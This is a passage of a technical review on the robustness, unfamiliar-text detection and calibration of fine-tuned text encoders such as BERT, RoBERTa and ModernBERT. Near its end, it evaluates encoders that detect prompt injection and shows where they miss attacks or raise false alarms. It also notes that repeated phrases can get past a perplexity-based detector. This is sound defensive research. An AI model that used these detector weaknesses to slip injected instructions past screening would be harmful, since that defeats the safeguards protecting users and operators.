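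Linear probing avoids the problem by keeping b₁ and b₂ fixed. Training then raises v to 2, which is correct for both kinds of review. Full fine-tuning after that changes no weights, because the error is already zero. Real encoders have imperfect features, so some error remains after linear probing, and full fine-tuning can still improve the features. But the encoder needs to change less, because the classification layer has already been trained.

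Kumar and colleagues proved a general version for networks with two linear layers, assuming that the pretrained features are good and that the OOD inputs vary in directions absent from the fine-tuning data. For deep networks, they relied on experiments with images. The table gives average accuracy over six ID test sets and ten OOD test sets.

| Method | ID | OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1 | 59.3 |
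| Linear probing | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| Linear probing, then full fine-tuning | 85.7 | 68.9 |

Linear probing beat full fine-tuning on eight of the ten OOD sets. The other two closely replicate their ID sets, so they involve little distribution shift for linear probing to help with. Full fine-tuning still scored lower, at 61.3% against 67.1% for linear probing, even when the researchers used OOD accuracy to choose the learning rate and stopping point.

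Measurements of the features support the theory less strongly. On one set of animal photographs, fine-tuning moved the features of ID images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of OOD images by 0.0167. The OOD features moved almost as much as the ID features, whereas in the linear example the feature does not change at all for the unfamiliar kind of review. Linear probing before fine-tuning reduced both distances to about 0.001, as the theory predicts.

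### Does the remedy work for text?

The theory could explain an earlier finding by Awadalla and colleagues that several GPT models lost effective robustness on question answering as they were fine-tuned on more examples. For text classifiers, though, the two-stage method has helped little. Yang and colleagues tested it in GLUE-X with the smaller RoBERTa, fine-tuned on MNLI. Linear probing followed by full fine-tuning did slightly better on OOD text than ordinary fine-tuning, and linear probing alone did badly.

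One likely reason is that the pretrained features were not good enough for the task. Kumar and colleagues' image encoders already separated many of the classes before fine-tuning, but RoBERTa's pretraining does not require any single vector to record whether one sentence follows from another. A classification layer trained on such vectors is a poor starting point for the second stage. The shifts may also have been too mild, since the OOD sets include MNLI mismatched, which is very similar to the training data.

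On BOSS, the benchmark with larger shifts, Yuan and colleagues compared five established robustness methods with ordinary fine-tuning. Some helped in particular cases, but overall they barely improved on it. Ordinary fine-tuning is therefore a reasonable default for comparing encoders, provided that each encoder gets suitable settings.

### ModernBERT's sensitivity to the learning rate

Newer encoders can be harder to tune. When Antoun and colleagues fine-tuned their French encoders for question answering in 2025, only ModernBERT models had runs that failed to converge. They also found ModernBERT particularly sensitive to the learning rate when they tuned its final version, which they had trained further on long documents.

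The failures were on question answering, and the tuned classifiers show no sign of unusual variation. On XNLI, the standard deviation over five seeds was 0.34 points for the ModernBERT trained on the shared corpus and 0.54 for the DeBERTaV3 model. These figures come from each model's best settings, so they do not show what happens with poor ones. Using one learning rate for every encoder could by itself lead a study to underestimate ModernBERT.

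### How many runs does a fair comparison need?

The answer depends on whether the comparison is between two checkpoints or two pretraining recipes. A developer who will deploy one of two released checkpoints needs to average out only the variation from fine-tuning. If σ is the standard deviation between runs and d is the difference to detect, a standard approximation for the number of runs per encoder is

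n ≈ 16σ² / d²

This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. For MNLI, σ is about 0.24, estimated from the range of scores in the 100 BERT runs, so four runs are enough to detect a half-point difference. For HANS's rearranged words, where σ is 12, detecting a 10-point difference takes 23 runs and a 5-point difference about 92.

A claim about pretraining recipes also needs repeated pretraining. With P pretraining runs per recipe and F fine-tuning runs on each, the standard error of the difference between two recipes is

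SE = √(2(σ_p²/P + σ_f²/(PF)))

where σ_p and σ_f are the standard deviations due to pretraining and fine-tuning. For all the HANS pairs whose hypothesis does not follow, the results of McCoy and colleagues and Sellam and colleagues suggest that both are roughly 5 points.

| Pretraining runs per recipe | Fine-tuning runs on each | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 5 | 7.7 |
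| 1 | 100 | 7.1 |
| 5 | 1 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.5 |

A difference must be about twice its standard error to be distinguishable from chance. With one pretraining run per recipe, the minimum is about 14 points, even with 100 fine-tuning runs. With five of each, the minimum falls to about 7 points.

In earlier work, Tu and colleagues fine-tuned each encoder with five seeds, and the smaller RoBERTa scored 11.6 points higher than the smaller BERT on HANS overall. By the same calculation, the standard error of this difference is about 4 points if RoBERTa varies as much between pretraining runs as BERT does, so the difference is probably real. The smaller RoBERTa's lead over the larger BERT was only 2.7 points, which could easily be due to chance.

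Researchers can detect smaller effects by pairing runs. Sellam and colleagues compared five encoders halfway through pretraining with the same five at the end. MNLI accuracy rose from 83.7% to 84.4%, and five pairs were enough to establish the gain (p < 0.001) because each encoder served as its own baseline. Researchers can't pair encoders with different architectures this way because they can't share a starting point.

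Each encoder should also get the same amount of tuning. If two encoders are equally good, but one team reports its best result from 20 runs and the other its best from five, the first will be ahead by about 0.7 standard deviations on average, or about 1.6 points for the larger BERT on MRPC. A fairer procedure is to try the same number of learning rates for each encoder, choose one by average ID validation score, and report the average of new runs at that setting, along with any that failed. OOD test data should not be used to choose the learning rate.

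Each encoder needs 17 fine-tuning runs per task if tuning covers four learning rates with three seeds each and the final score comes from five new runs. Five pretraining runs per recipe raise this to 85, or 170 for two recipes. Pretraining requires much more computation. Each MultiBERTs encoder took about 1,728 hours on Google's TPU chips, so ten would take more than 17,000. Researchers without these resources can still compare released checkpoints, but their conclusions may not apply to the pretraining recipes in general.

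## Can a classifier tell when a text is unfamiliar?

Classifiers built on pretrained encoders usually give lower confidence on unfamiliar text, and do so more consistently than older classifiers, but they still miss some of it or raise many false alarms. Detection matters most where accuracy can't be maintained, because a system that detects unfamiliar text can abstain or pass it to a person. It also matters for texts that belong to no known class, because softmax divides all the probability among the existing classes. A film-review classifier, for example, labels a post about motorcycle repair as positive or negative.

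### From confidence to an alarm

The simplest method uses the probability that the classifier gives to its chosen class, called the maximum softmax probability. The anomaly score is

s(x) = 1 − max_k p(y = k | x)

and the system raises an alarm if the score is above a threshold. Suppose a classifier's confidence is 0.99, 0.95 and 0.70 on three ID reviews, and 0.80 and 0.60 on two OOD texts.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random OOD text gets a higher anomaly score than a random ID text. In the example, the OOD text has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 83%, compared with 50% for guessing.

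The false alarm rate at 95% recall, or FAR95, is the share of ID texts that are flagged as OOD when the threshold is set to flag only as many texts as needed to catch 95% of OOD texts. In the example, this means catching both OOD texts, so every text with confidence of 0.80 or less must be flagged. That includes one of the three ID reviews, so the FAR95 is 33%. Lower is better, and guessing gives 95%.

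### Film-review classifiers on other kinds of text

Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned models on film-review snippets from SST-2, then compared the models' confidence on SST-2 test examples with their confidence on five other datasets. These were newsgroup posts (20 Newsgroups), image captions (Multi30K), English sentences from a translation dataset (WMT16), and sentence pairs from RTE and SNLI. The table gives averages over these five.

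| Model | FAR95 (lower is better) | AUROC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, word2vec | 92.2% | 49.3% |
| Bag of words | 88.4% | 54.2% |
| ConvNet, GloVe | 63.1% | 72.5% |
| DistilBERT | 42.5% | 83.1% |
| BERT, smaller | 33.0% | 88.1% |
| BERT, larger | 30.5% | 88.4% |
| RoBERTa, larger | 43.0% | 88.7% |

The older models had false alarm rates between 63% and 92%, and some did worse than guessing on individual datasets. On newsgroup posts, the bag-of-words model had an AUROC of 17%, so it was usually more confident about a newsgroup post than about a film review. Length may be one reason, since a model that adds up evidence word by word can reach an extreme score on a long post even if no single word is informative.

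All the encoders did better, but none did well enough to run unattended. To catch 95% of the out-of-distribution texts, the larger BERT would send about 305 of every 1,000 ordinary film reviews to a person. RoBERTa lost the least accuracy between the two film-review datasets and had a slightly higher AUROC than the other encoders, but it would send about 430.

### How the two measures can disagree

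AUROC averages over all pairs of one ID and one OOD text, while FAR95 depends heavily on the OOD texts hardest to detect. Suppose detector A gives 90 of 100 OOD texts lower confidence than any ID text, but gives the other ten higher confidence than 60% of the ID texts. Its AUROC is 0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 40%, or 94%. To catch 95 OOD texts, however, it has to flag some of those ten, and it then also flags 60% of the ID texts, so its FAR95 is 60%. Detector B gives every OOD text lower confidence than 80% of the ID texts and higher confidence than the other 20%. Its AUROC is lower than A's, at 80%, but its FAR95 is better, at 20%.

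RoBERTa's results resemble detector A's on two of the five datasets. On image captions, its AUROC was only slightly below the larger BERT's (89% against 91%), but its FAR95 was 61% against BERT's 23%. On the translation sentences, its FAR95 was 65% against 44%. RoBERTa probably gave very high confidence to a small share of these texts. Some of them may express a sentiment, such as a caption about laughing children, and a confident "positive" for such a text is not clearly a mistake. On newsgroup posts, RoBERTa had the lower FAR95, at 22% against 29%.

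FAR95 is more useful when missing an unfamiliar text would have serious consequences. The two encoders' average AUROCs differ by only 0.3 points, and without repeated training runs, that difference gives little reason to prefer either encoder on AUROC.

*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) reports a similar disagreement among encoders that detect unauthorized instructions inserted into a prompt. On in-distribution text, RoBERTa had a higher F1 than DeBERTa, but DeBERTa caught substantially more attacks when at most 1% of harmless prompts could be flagged.

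### New background or new meaning?

In *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, Arora, Huang and He (2021) objected to tests that pair datasets from different tasks, because users usually know what a classifier is for and seldom give it input meant for another task. They divided more realistic shifts into two types. In a background shift, the features that change are unrelated to the label. For example, book reviews contain "book" where film reviews contain "movie", but "beautifully" is praise in both. In a semantic shift, the features that determine the label change, usually because a new class appears, as when a flight-booking assistant receives a request for meal vouchers.

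Confidence should respond mainly to semantic shifts. Let φ_s be a text's semantic features and φ_b its background features. If the two are independent and φ_b is also independent of the label, then

p(y | x) ∝ p(φ_s | y) p(y)

The background features have dropped out, so an ideal classifier's confidence would stay the same however much they changed. A language model, by contrast, estimates the probability of the whole text. Arora and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on the ID text and used its perplexity as an alternative anomaly score:

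perplexity(x) = exp(−(1/T) Σ_t log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}))

Here T is the number of tokens, and perplexity is high when the tokens are hard to predict. The table compares the AUROC of perplexity with that of the smaller RoBERTa's confidence.

| ID → OOD text | Type of shift | AUROC, RoBERTa confidence | AUROC, GPT-2 perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 → IMDb | Background | 66.2% | 97.9% |
| SST-2 → Yelp | Background | 57.5% | 98.7% |
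| SNLI → MNLI | Background | 75.6% | 96.7% |
| Five news topics → 36 others | Semantic | 78.9% | 60.2% |
| Four Wikipedia classes → ten others | Semantic | 88.8% | 75.4% |

Perplexity was better than confidence at detecting unfamiliar texts in 11 of 12 background shifts, where the style of writing changes. Confidence was better in both semantic shifts, where new classes appear. The right detector therefore depends on which kind of shift a developer expects.

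The low score on Yelp is not necessarily a failure, because RoBERTa was as accurate on Yelp as on SST-2 and its confidence there was justified. A perfect detector of unfamiliar text would send every IMDb review to a person, even though RoBERTa classified 92 of every 100 correctly. If the aim is to avoid mistakes, the system should flag texts that the classifier is likely to get wrong, whatever their source.

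A model's confidence can also become a poor guide to its mistakes when the text is unfamiliar. *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition Under Domain Shift* (2026) tested how well an encoder's confidence separated its correct answers from its errors when it searched text for names. The AUROC was 92.2% on familiar text, 63.3% on news and 61.5% on tweets.

On HANS, the challenge set for word overlap, the AUROC of RoBERTa's confidence was 55.0%, close to guessing. Arora and colleagues explain that the spurious cue is still present in these examples, so the classifier remains confident. GPT-2's perplexity identified HANS sentences almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 98.3%. But perplexity's AUROC fell to 19.6% on MNLI examples with "and true is true" added five times to the premise, because repeated phrases are easy to predict. Someone could exploit this to get past a perplexity-based detector.

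### Measuring distance from the training examples

A third kind of detector ignores the classifier's output and measures how far a text's vector lies from those of the fine-tuning examples. Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*, used the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

d(x) = min_c (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

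Here h is the encoder's vector for the text, μ_c is the average vector of class c, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the ID vectors around their class averages. Suppose these vectors have a variance of 4 in one direction and 0.25 in another, with no correlation. A text 2 units from the class average has a distance of 2²/4 = 1 if it lies in the first direction and 2²/0.25 = 16 if it lies in the second. The text in the second direction looks less familiar because ID texts vary less in that direction.

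Podolskiy and colleagues tested this on requests to dialogue assistants, which the classifier sorts by intent, such as asking for the weather. They fine-tuned each model on the known intents and then measured how well it detected requests outside them. On CLINC150, which has 150 intents, replacing RoBERTa's confidence with Mahalanobis distance lowered the FAR95 from 11.6% to 6.8%, averaged over ten runs. After fine-tuning, the vectors of known requests lay close to their class averages and varied in relatively few directions. The vectors of unknown requests varied more in the remaining directions, which the Mahalanobis distance weights heavily.

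The distance method depends on the quality of the vectors. It did worse than confidence on one of the datasets when used with a ConvNet built on GloVe vectors. Distillation made confidence a weaker detector but barely affected the distance method, so DistilBERT's high false alarm rate in the film-review test might be partly due to the choice of score. RoBERTa detected unknown requests better than BERT, which Podolskiy and colleagues attributed to its pretraining data.

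Unfamiliar requests were hardest to detect when they were close in meaning to a known intent. The system accepted "read my friend's text message", for example, because one of the known intents was sending a text message. The method may also need many examples, since the covariance matrix for vectors of 768 numbers has about 295,000 distinct entries. *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) proposes a correction for small datasets. A 2024 review, *Research and application of Transformer based anomaly detection model*, concludes that Mahalanobis distance has some advantage over other scores, but not a decisive one.

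### Detection without fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can also remove information that a detector needs. In *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023) compared Mahalanobis distances from the smaller RoBERTa's pretrained weights with those from fine-tuned versions. They set the threshold to accept 95% of ID texts and reported the share of OOD texts that the detector wrongly accepted. This measure is the reverse of FAR95, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but lower is also better here and guessing also gives 95%.

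| ID → OOD text | OOD texts accepted, fine-tuned | OOD texts accepted, pretrained only |
|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts → RTE | 28.5% | 0.0% |
| IMDb → SST-2 | 61.8% | 0.4% |
| Some news topics → other news topics | 46.7% | 93.9% |

Without fine-tuning, RoBERTa's vectors formed separate clusters for different domains, so text from another domain was easy to detect. Fine-tuning split the in-distribution cluster into one cluster per class, and out-of-distribution texts often fell between them. When the out-of-distribution texts came from the same news source and differed only in topic, their pretrained vectors overlapped almost completely with those of the in-distribution texts, and fine-tuning helped separate the two groups.

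This explains why Podolskiy and colleagues found fine-tuning essential. Their out-of-distribution requests resembled the in-distribution ones in style and differed mostly in what the user wanted, like the unfamiliar news topics in the third row.

The near-perfect results also come from easy comparisons. In Arora and colleagues' experiments, a bag-of-words classifier trained on samples of both SST-2 and IMDb told the two apart perfectly. *OpenAutoNLU* (2026), a software library for building text classifiers, uses a more graded test, with OOD texts ranging from unseen classes in a familiar category to gibberish.

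A developer who wants one network to both classify texts and detect unfamiliar ones has to compromise. Uppaal and colleagues suggest stopping fine-tuning early, because detection across domains got worse with more training. Linear probing leaves the pretrained vectors intact, but in their experiment it reached only 61% in-distribution accuracy, compared with 86% for full fine-tuning. Keeping a second, unmodified encoder for detection would avoid the compromise but require another pass over each text.

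### Can the confidence itself be trusted?

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 70% of its answers with a confidence of 0.7 are correct. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the mismatch:

ECE = Σ_k (b_k / n) |acc(k) − conf(k)|

where b_k of the n predictions fall into bin k. Suppose 60 of 100 predictions have an average confidence of 0.95 and 54 of them are correct, while the other 40 average 0.70 and 24 are correct. The mismatches are 0.05 and 0.10, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07, or 7%.

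Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, measured calibration for BERT, RoBERTa and the older ESIM network. In the third test, the model chooses the most plausible continuation of a sentence. Each table cell gives the expected calibration error (ECE) in percent, first on in-distribution (ID) text and then on out-of-distribution (OOD) text, averaged over five runs.

| ID → OOD text | ESIM | BERT | RoBERTa |
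|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI → MNLI | 1.33 → 12.78 | 2.54 → 7.03 | 1.93 → 3.62 |
| QQP → Twitter paraphrases | 3.65 → 8.38 | 2.71 → 8.51 | 2.33 → 9.55 |
| SWAG → HellaSWAG | 7.01 → 19.57 | 2.49 → 12.62 | 1.76 → 11.93 |

Desai and Durrett found that calibration got worse under every shift they tested. BERT and RoBERTa were much better calibrated than ESIM on two of the out-of-distribution tests, but not on the Twitter paraphrases, where RoBERTa had the largest calibration error of the three. RoBERTa was better calibrated than BERT in the other five comparisons, and they attribute this advantage to RoBERTa's pretraining as a whole.

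The usual correction, temperature scaling, divides the scores z by a number T before the softmax. In the earlier film review example, with scores of −0.6 and 1.9, setting T = 2 lowers the confidence from 0.92 to 0.78 without changing the answer. With T chosen on ID data, RoBERTa's calibration error fell below 1% on all three ID tests. Under shift, it fell from 3.62% to 1.46% on MNLI, but only from 11.93% to 11.22% on HellaSWAG. The best T for HellaSWAG would have been 2.77, but the value chosen on ID data was 1.10.

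Label smoothing, which trains the classifier towards a probability of 0.9 for the correct class instead of 1, reduced RoBERTa's error on HellaSWAG to 2.14% but raised its error on SWAG from 1.76% to 8.81%. The method therefore suits developers who expect a large shift better than those who expect mostly familiar text.

A classifier can have low calibration error even if its confidence is useless for detection. For example, a classifier that is right 40% of the time and always has a confidence of 0.4 is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't identify which answers to check. In a two-class task, temperature scaling doesn't change how texts rank by confidence, so it can't improve detection as measured by AUROC and FAR95, which depend only on that ranking. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) also warns that expected calibration error (ECE) can be biased and depends on the choice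 of bins.

*To Predict or Not to Predict?* (2026) found a similar split when it tested classifiers on new domains and languages. Scores based on dropout, which measure how much predictions vary when parts of the network are randomly switched off, were well calibrated, particularly in English, but older outlier-detection methods were often better for choosing which predictions to withhold.

### DeBERTaV3 and ModernBERT

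Recent experiments with newer encoders give some evidence of how well their scores hold up under a shift, but not of whether they detect unfamiliar text. *Team DACTYL at PAN 2026* (2026) fine-tuned the larger DeBERTaV3 and ModernBERT to recognise AI-written text. On a dataset left out of training, both models reached an AUROC of at least 93%, which measures how well their scores separate AI-written from human-written text. On another external test set, DeBERTaV3 reached 98.2% and ModernBERT 92.7%, although ModernBERT did better on an average of five measures. Recalibrating ModernBERT improved this average on the main test sets but not on that external one, much as temperature scaling helped BERT and RoBERTa less under large shifts.

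*Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (2025) reports a similar test in which ModernBERT did better than RoBERTa and DeBERTaV3, with an AUROC of 98.6% on in-distribution text and 94.3% on text from four new domains and a new language model. RoBERTa's results on Yelp show that a classifier can rank new texts this well and still give no sign that they are new. To learn which encoder best detects unfamiliar text, researchers would need to compare their anomaly scores on familiar and unfamiliar text, with both background and semantic shifts.

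## Are encoders still a sound choice beside large generative models?

Fine-tuned encoders are still a sound choice for developers who have a fixed set of classes, thousands of labelled examples and a lot of text to classify. They are about as accurate as large generative models on text from the same source as the labelled examples, and they cost far less to run. Generative models often do better on text from other sources, especially after fine-tuning, so a developer who expects a shift should test both on a sample of the new text.

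### Prompted models on BOSS

A generative model can classify text without further training if the prompt describes the classes and asks for a label. In-context learning adds a few labelled examples to the prompt but leaves the model's weights unchanged. In 2023, Yuan and colleagues tried both methods on BOSS, their benchmark of large shifts. They tested LLaMA-7B, OpenAI's text-davinci-003 and gpt-3.5-turbo, and two smaller models, T0-3B and T5-3B. For comparison, they fine-tuned a smaller T5 on the full in-distribution (ID) training sets. The table gives scores for that T5 and for the two OpenAI models with ID examples in their prompts.

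| Task | Test set | Fine-tuned T5 | text-davinci-003 | gpt-3.5-turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Amazon (ID) | 90.94 | 84.60 | 87.75 |
| Sentiment | DynaSent | 47.38 | 74.88 | 77.18 |
| Sentiment | SemEval | 49.90 | 68.88 | 65.26 |
| Sentiment | SST | 75.16 | 77.23 | 75.07 |
| Toxicity | Civil Comments (ID) | 88.63 | 78.18 | 60.16 |
| Toxicity | AdvCivil | 50.67 | 65.98 | 80.56 |
| Toxicity | Implicit Hate | 62.29 | 61.96 | 54.67 |
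| Toxicity | ToxiGen | 65.74 | 77.00 | 76.07 |
| Inference | MNLI (ID) | 89.40 | 71.21 | 68.12 |
| Inference | ANLI | 36.19 | 50.88 | 49.47 |
| Inference | ContractNLI | 37.06 | 55.33 | 49.59 |
| Inference | WANLI | 63.32 | 53.32 | 49.47 |

The fine-tuned T5 did best on all three in-distribution tests, by 3 to 28 points. On out-of-distribution text, text-davinci-003 beat it on seven of nine tests, four of them by more than 15 points. The clearest exception is WANLI, where T5 led by 10 points. WANLI's sentence pairs imitate difficult patterns from MNLI, so T5's fine-tuning on MNLI may have prepared it unusually well.

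The selection rule for BOSS favours datasets on which a fine-tuned T5 did badly, which exaggerates the generative models' advantage. Some of these datasets may also have been in the large models' pretraining data. And T5 is not a BERT-style encoder, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about BERT or RoBERTa.

### Hate speech from five sources

In *xList-Hate*, Girón, Miralles and colleagues (2026) compared four encoders with eight newer generative models that had 1 billion to 27 billion weights. They fine-tuned each model separately on three datasets: Measuring Hate Speech, a large and varied collection; HateXplain, which contains social media posts; and Stormfront, from a white supremacist forum. They tested each classifier on the other two datasets and on two more. ETHOS contains short social media texts, and HateCheck consists of examples written to test particular abilities, such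 as recognising that a post quotes a slur to condemn it.

The table reports AUROC, which here measures how well a model ranks hateful texts above harmless ones. Each cell gives the ID score, then the average over the four OOD test sets. The model in the last row was tested on the same sets but wasn't trained on any of the three datasets. Its OOD averages are calculated from the published scores.

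| Model | Measuring Hate Speech | HateXplain | Stormfront |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.9 → 74.2 | 86.6 → 68.8 | 84.5 → 66.5 |
| RoBERTa | 87.2 → 73.8 | 87.3 → 70.9 | 89.0 → 75.1 |
| ModernBERT | 87.7 → 75.1 | 85.9 → 68.0 | 85.6 → 69.4 |
| Llama 3, 1B, fine-tuned | 89.4 → 85.1 | 91.1 → 78.8 | 92.7 → 78.9 |
| Gemma 3, 4B, fine-tuned | 90.7 → 88.6 | 92.1 → 88.4 | 92.2 → 86.1 |
| Mistral, 24B, fine-tuned | 91.2 → 91.0 | 92.4 → 65.8 | 93.4 → 80.9 |
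| Mistral, 24B, prompted | 68.6 → 78.8 | 62.5 → 80.3 | 81.5 → 75.6 |

Fine-tuning eight generative models on each of three training sets produced 24 classifiers, and 23 of them had a higher OOD average than the best encoder trained on the same data. Even the 1-billion-weight Llama 3 outperformed the best encoder. It has about ten times as many weights as the encoders, but it can run on a single graphics processor.

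Most of the encoders' disadvantage against the prompted model in the table comes from HateCheck. Without HateCheck, RoBERTa's OOD averages for the three training sets are 76.2, 75.6 and 76.0, compared with 75.8, 77.8 and 71.5 for the prompted Mistral. On real posts, RoBERTa therefore did about as well as a prompted model roughly 200 times its size. The HateCheck results are still a warning that an encoder relying on hateful words will misread condemnation and negation.

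ModernBERT, the newest encoder in the comparison, was slightly ahead of BERT and RoBERTa when trained on Measuring Hate Speech but well behind RoBERTa when trained on Stormfront. Girón and colleagues used one learning rate for every model, which may have disadvantaged ModernBERT, and they do not report how much results varied between seeds. Still, a newer design does not guarantee robustness. *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability in Clinical Neuroscience* (2026) reports that ModernBERT was the best of six encoders on one clinical dataset, with 72% accuracy, but reached about 55% on another.

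The table omits DeBERTa because at least one of its runs evidently failed. After training on HateXplain, its ID score was 14.9, far below the 50 expected from random guessing, so it usually scored harmless posts higher than harmful ones. Its OOD average was 28.8. The low ID score makes it the most robust model by the paper's relative measure, OOD score divided by ID score, at 194%.

Generative models can also lose robustness when fine-tuned. Training on HateXplain raised Mistral's score on that dataset from 62.5 to 92.4, but lowered its average on the other four datasets from 80.3 to 65.8. Girón and colleagues propose leaving the model's weights unchanged. Mistral answers ten yes-or-no questions about each text, such as whether it targets a protected group, and a small decision tree learns from labelled examples how to combine the answers. Trained on HateXplain, this system averaged 90.1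 on the other datasets. Answering all ten questions took 1.2 seconds per text on one graphics processor.

Fine-tuning on several sources at once may also help. *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on a collection of hate-speech datasets. It generally did better on datasets left out of training than the same model prompted without fine-tuning.

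Some of the drop in performance in all these experiments comes from different definitions of hate speech. A prompted generative model is easier to adapt to a new definition. If a website decides to allow insults against politicians, a developer can add the rule to the prompt the same day, whereas an encoder needs new labelled examples.

Results for prompted models also go out of date quickly. In *Causal Reasoning Favors Encoders* (2025), GPT-4.1 scored 64% and 65% on two reasoning datasets, and GPT-5 scored 100% on both. Girón and colleagues tested models much weaker than the strongest available in late 2026, so their results probably underestimate what prompting can now achieve. But newer models are not always consistent. *SMARTER* (2025) reports tests of GPT-5's chat version with 16 examples per class in the prompt. Over three seeds, the model's macro-F1 (the average of the per-class F1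 scores) stayed between 0.61 and 0.63 on HateXplain but ranged from 0.29 to 0.51 on a dataset of implicit hate.

### What each input costs

Encoders have a much clearer advantage in cost. Valdes Gonzalez (2026), in *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, fine-tuned BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa on four datasets and compared them with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted with and without examples. All the tests were in-distribution for the encoders. The table gives the best macro-F1 for each kind of model and the range of costs in dollars per million texts, at January 2026 prices.

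| Dataset | Best encoder | Best prompted model | Cost, encoders | Cost, prompted models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb, film reviews | 94.84 | 96.48 | 12–33 | 843–2,120 |
| SST-2, review snippets | 94.42 | 94.41 | 5–8 | 192–600 |
| AG News, topics | 94.63 | 91.35 | 6–10 | 276–1,272 |
| DBPedia, 14 subject classes | 99.40 | 98.83 | 7–11 | 463–2,702 |

The cost of a prompted model depends on the length of the prompt. For each IMDb review, GPT-4o processed an average of 333 input tokens, at $2.50 per million, and generated one output token, at $10 per million, which comes to $843 for a million reviews. The encoders ran on rented servers at $53 per million seconds, and RoBERTa took 0.62 seconds per review, which comes to $33 for a million reviews.

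An encoder isn't always faster, though. GPT-4o's median response time on IMDb was 0.34 seconds, little more than half of RoBERTa's, because RoBERTa ran on two ordinary processor cores and the reviews are long. On the short SST-2 snippets, RoBERTa took 0.13 seconds and GPT-4o 0.38. RoBERTa can be much faster on a graphics processor. In *Best of Both Worlds* (Mathur, Popuri and colleagues, 2026), which sorted survey responses into 16 classes, RoBERTa processed 10,000 responses in 12 minutes on a modest graphics processor, while GPT-3.5 took 6 hours.

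These figures leave out the cost of labels. Valdes Gonzalez's encoders were trained on between 25,000 and 560,000 labelled examples, while the prompted models had at most a few per class. Suppose 5,000 labels are enough and cost 20 cents each, or $1,000 in total. On texts as long as IMDb reviews, RoBERTa saves about $810 per million compared with GPT-4o, so the savings cover the cost of the labels after about 1.2 million reviews. On texts as short as SST-2 snippets, they cover it after about 5.4 million. A developer classifying 50,000 documents once should probably use a prompt and label only enough documents to check the results.

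Encoders and generative models can also work together. Mathur and colleagues got their best result, an F1 of 97.5%, by combining RoBERTa with GPT-3.5, at 4.4% of the cost of running GPT-3.5 alone. Such a combination may not perform as well at so low a cost under distribution shift. A system that passes a text to the generative model only when the encoder's confidence is low will keep the encoder's confident mistakes, which become more common on unfamiliar text.

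### Encoders that detect prompt injection

Prompt injection detectors, which look for unauthorised instructions inserted into a prompt, must be fast because they screen every request. They also face constant distribution shift because attackers change their wording. Since almost all requests are harmless, false alarms must be rare.

*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* compares RoBERTa and DeBERTa with simpler detectors, including a classifier based on weighted word counts. All were trained on 694 prompts from three public collections. The three out-of-distribution (OOD) tests are a broad test that pairs harmful requests with ordinary instructions, a test that pairs attacks with harmless prompts containing suspicious words such as "ignore", and a larger standard benchmark. The table gives macro-F1, then the percentage of attacks caught when the detector may flag at most 1% of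 harmless prompts, averaged over three splits of the training data.

| Test set | Word counts | RoBERTa | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID | 59.5; 27.6% | 95.4; 55.1% | 93.5; 74.4% |
| Broad shift | 49.6; 11.1% | 74.8; 43.6% | 75.3; 33.7% |
| Harmless prompts with suspicious words | 80.8; 23.2% | 63.6; 11.1% | 73.1; 35.2% |
| Standard benchmark | 67.3; 3.8% | 64.3; 10.0% | 63.7; 9.8% |

No detector was best in every test. RoBERTa's lead in macro-F1 on in-distribution text and DeBERTa's lead at the 1% limit both reversed under the broad shift. The paper describes DeBERTa as slightly more robust in broad settings, where it led by half a point of macro-F1, but scores varied by about 3 to 4 points between splits. The word-count classifier, the weakest on in-distribution text, had the highest macro-F1 on harmless prompts containing suspicious words.

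The ID result at the 1% limit is also fragile. The ID test set has only 40 harmless prompts, so one false alarm puts the rate at 2.5%. To stay below 1%, a detector must flag none of them, so its score depends entirely on the harmless prompt that looks most like an attack.

The detection rates at 1% false positives are optimistic for the OOD tests too, because the thresholds were fitted to each test set. An operator has to fix the threshold in advance, and on new text it may flag far more than 1% of harmless prompts. Even at exactly 1%, most alarms would be false if 20 of every 10,000 requests were attacks. RoBERTa, which detects 43.6% of attacks under the broad shift, would catch about 9 of them and flag about 100 harmless requests.

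Using a ready-made detector doesn't avoid these problems. LLM Guard's detector, which is built on DeBERTaV3, had a macro-F1 of 72.4 on the standard benchmark, higher than either fine-tuned encoder. Its score fell to 45.4 on the harmless prompts with suspicious words, and it caught no attacks at the 1% limit.

### Choosing an encoder for a known shift

Model rankings change from test to test, so a small comparison on the kind of text the classifier will handle is more informative than published averages. Suppose a company has 20,000 labelled comments from news websites and wants to screen user-reported comments on a gaming forum. All the numbers in this example are hypothetical.

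The company begins by describing the shift. Forum comments are shorter and full of slang, and the share of abuse may differ. It must also check whether the labelling rule changes. If the forum allows players to threaten each other's characters, some of the news labels will be wrong for the forum.

Next, staff label 1,500 randomly chosen reported comments and find that 300 are abusive and the rest harmless. They use half of the sample, with 150 abusive comments and 600 harmless ones, to choose an encoder and a threshold, and keep the other half for a final check.

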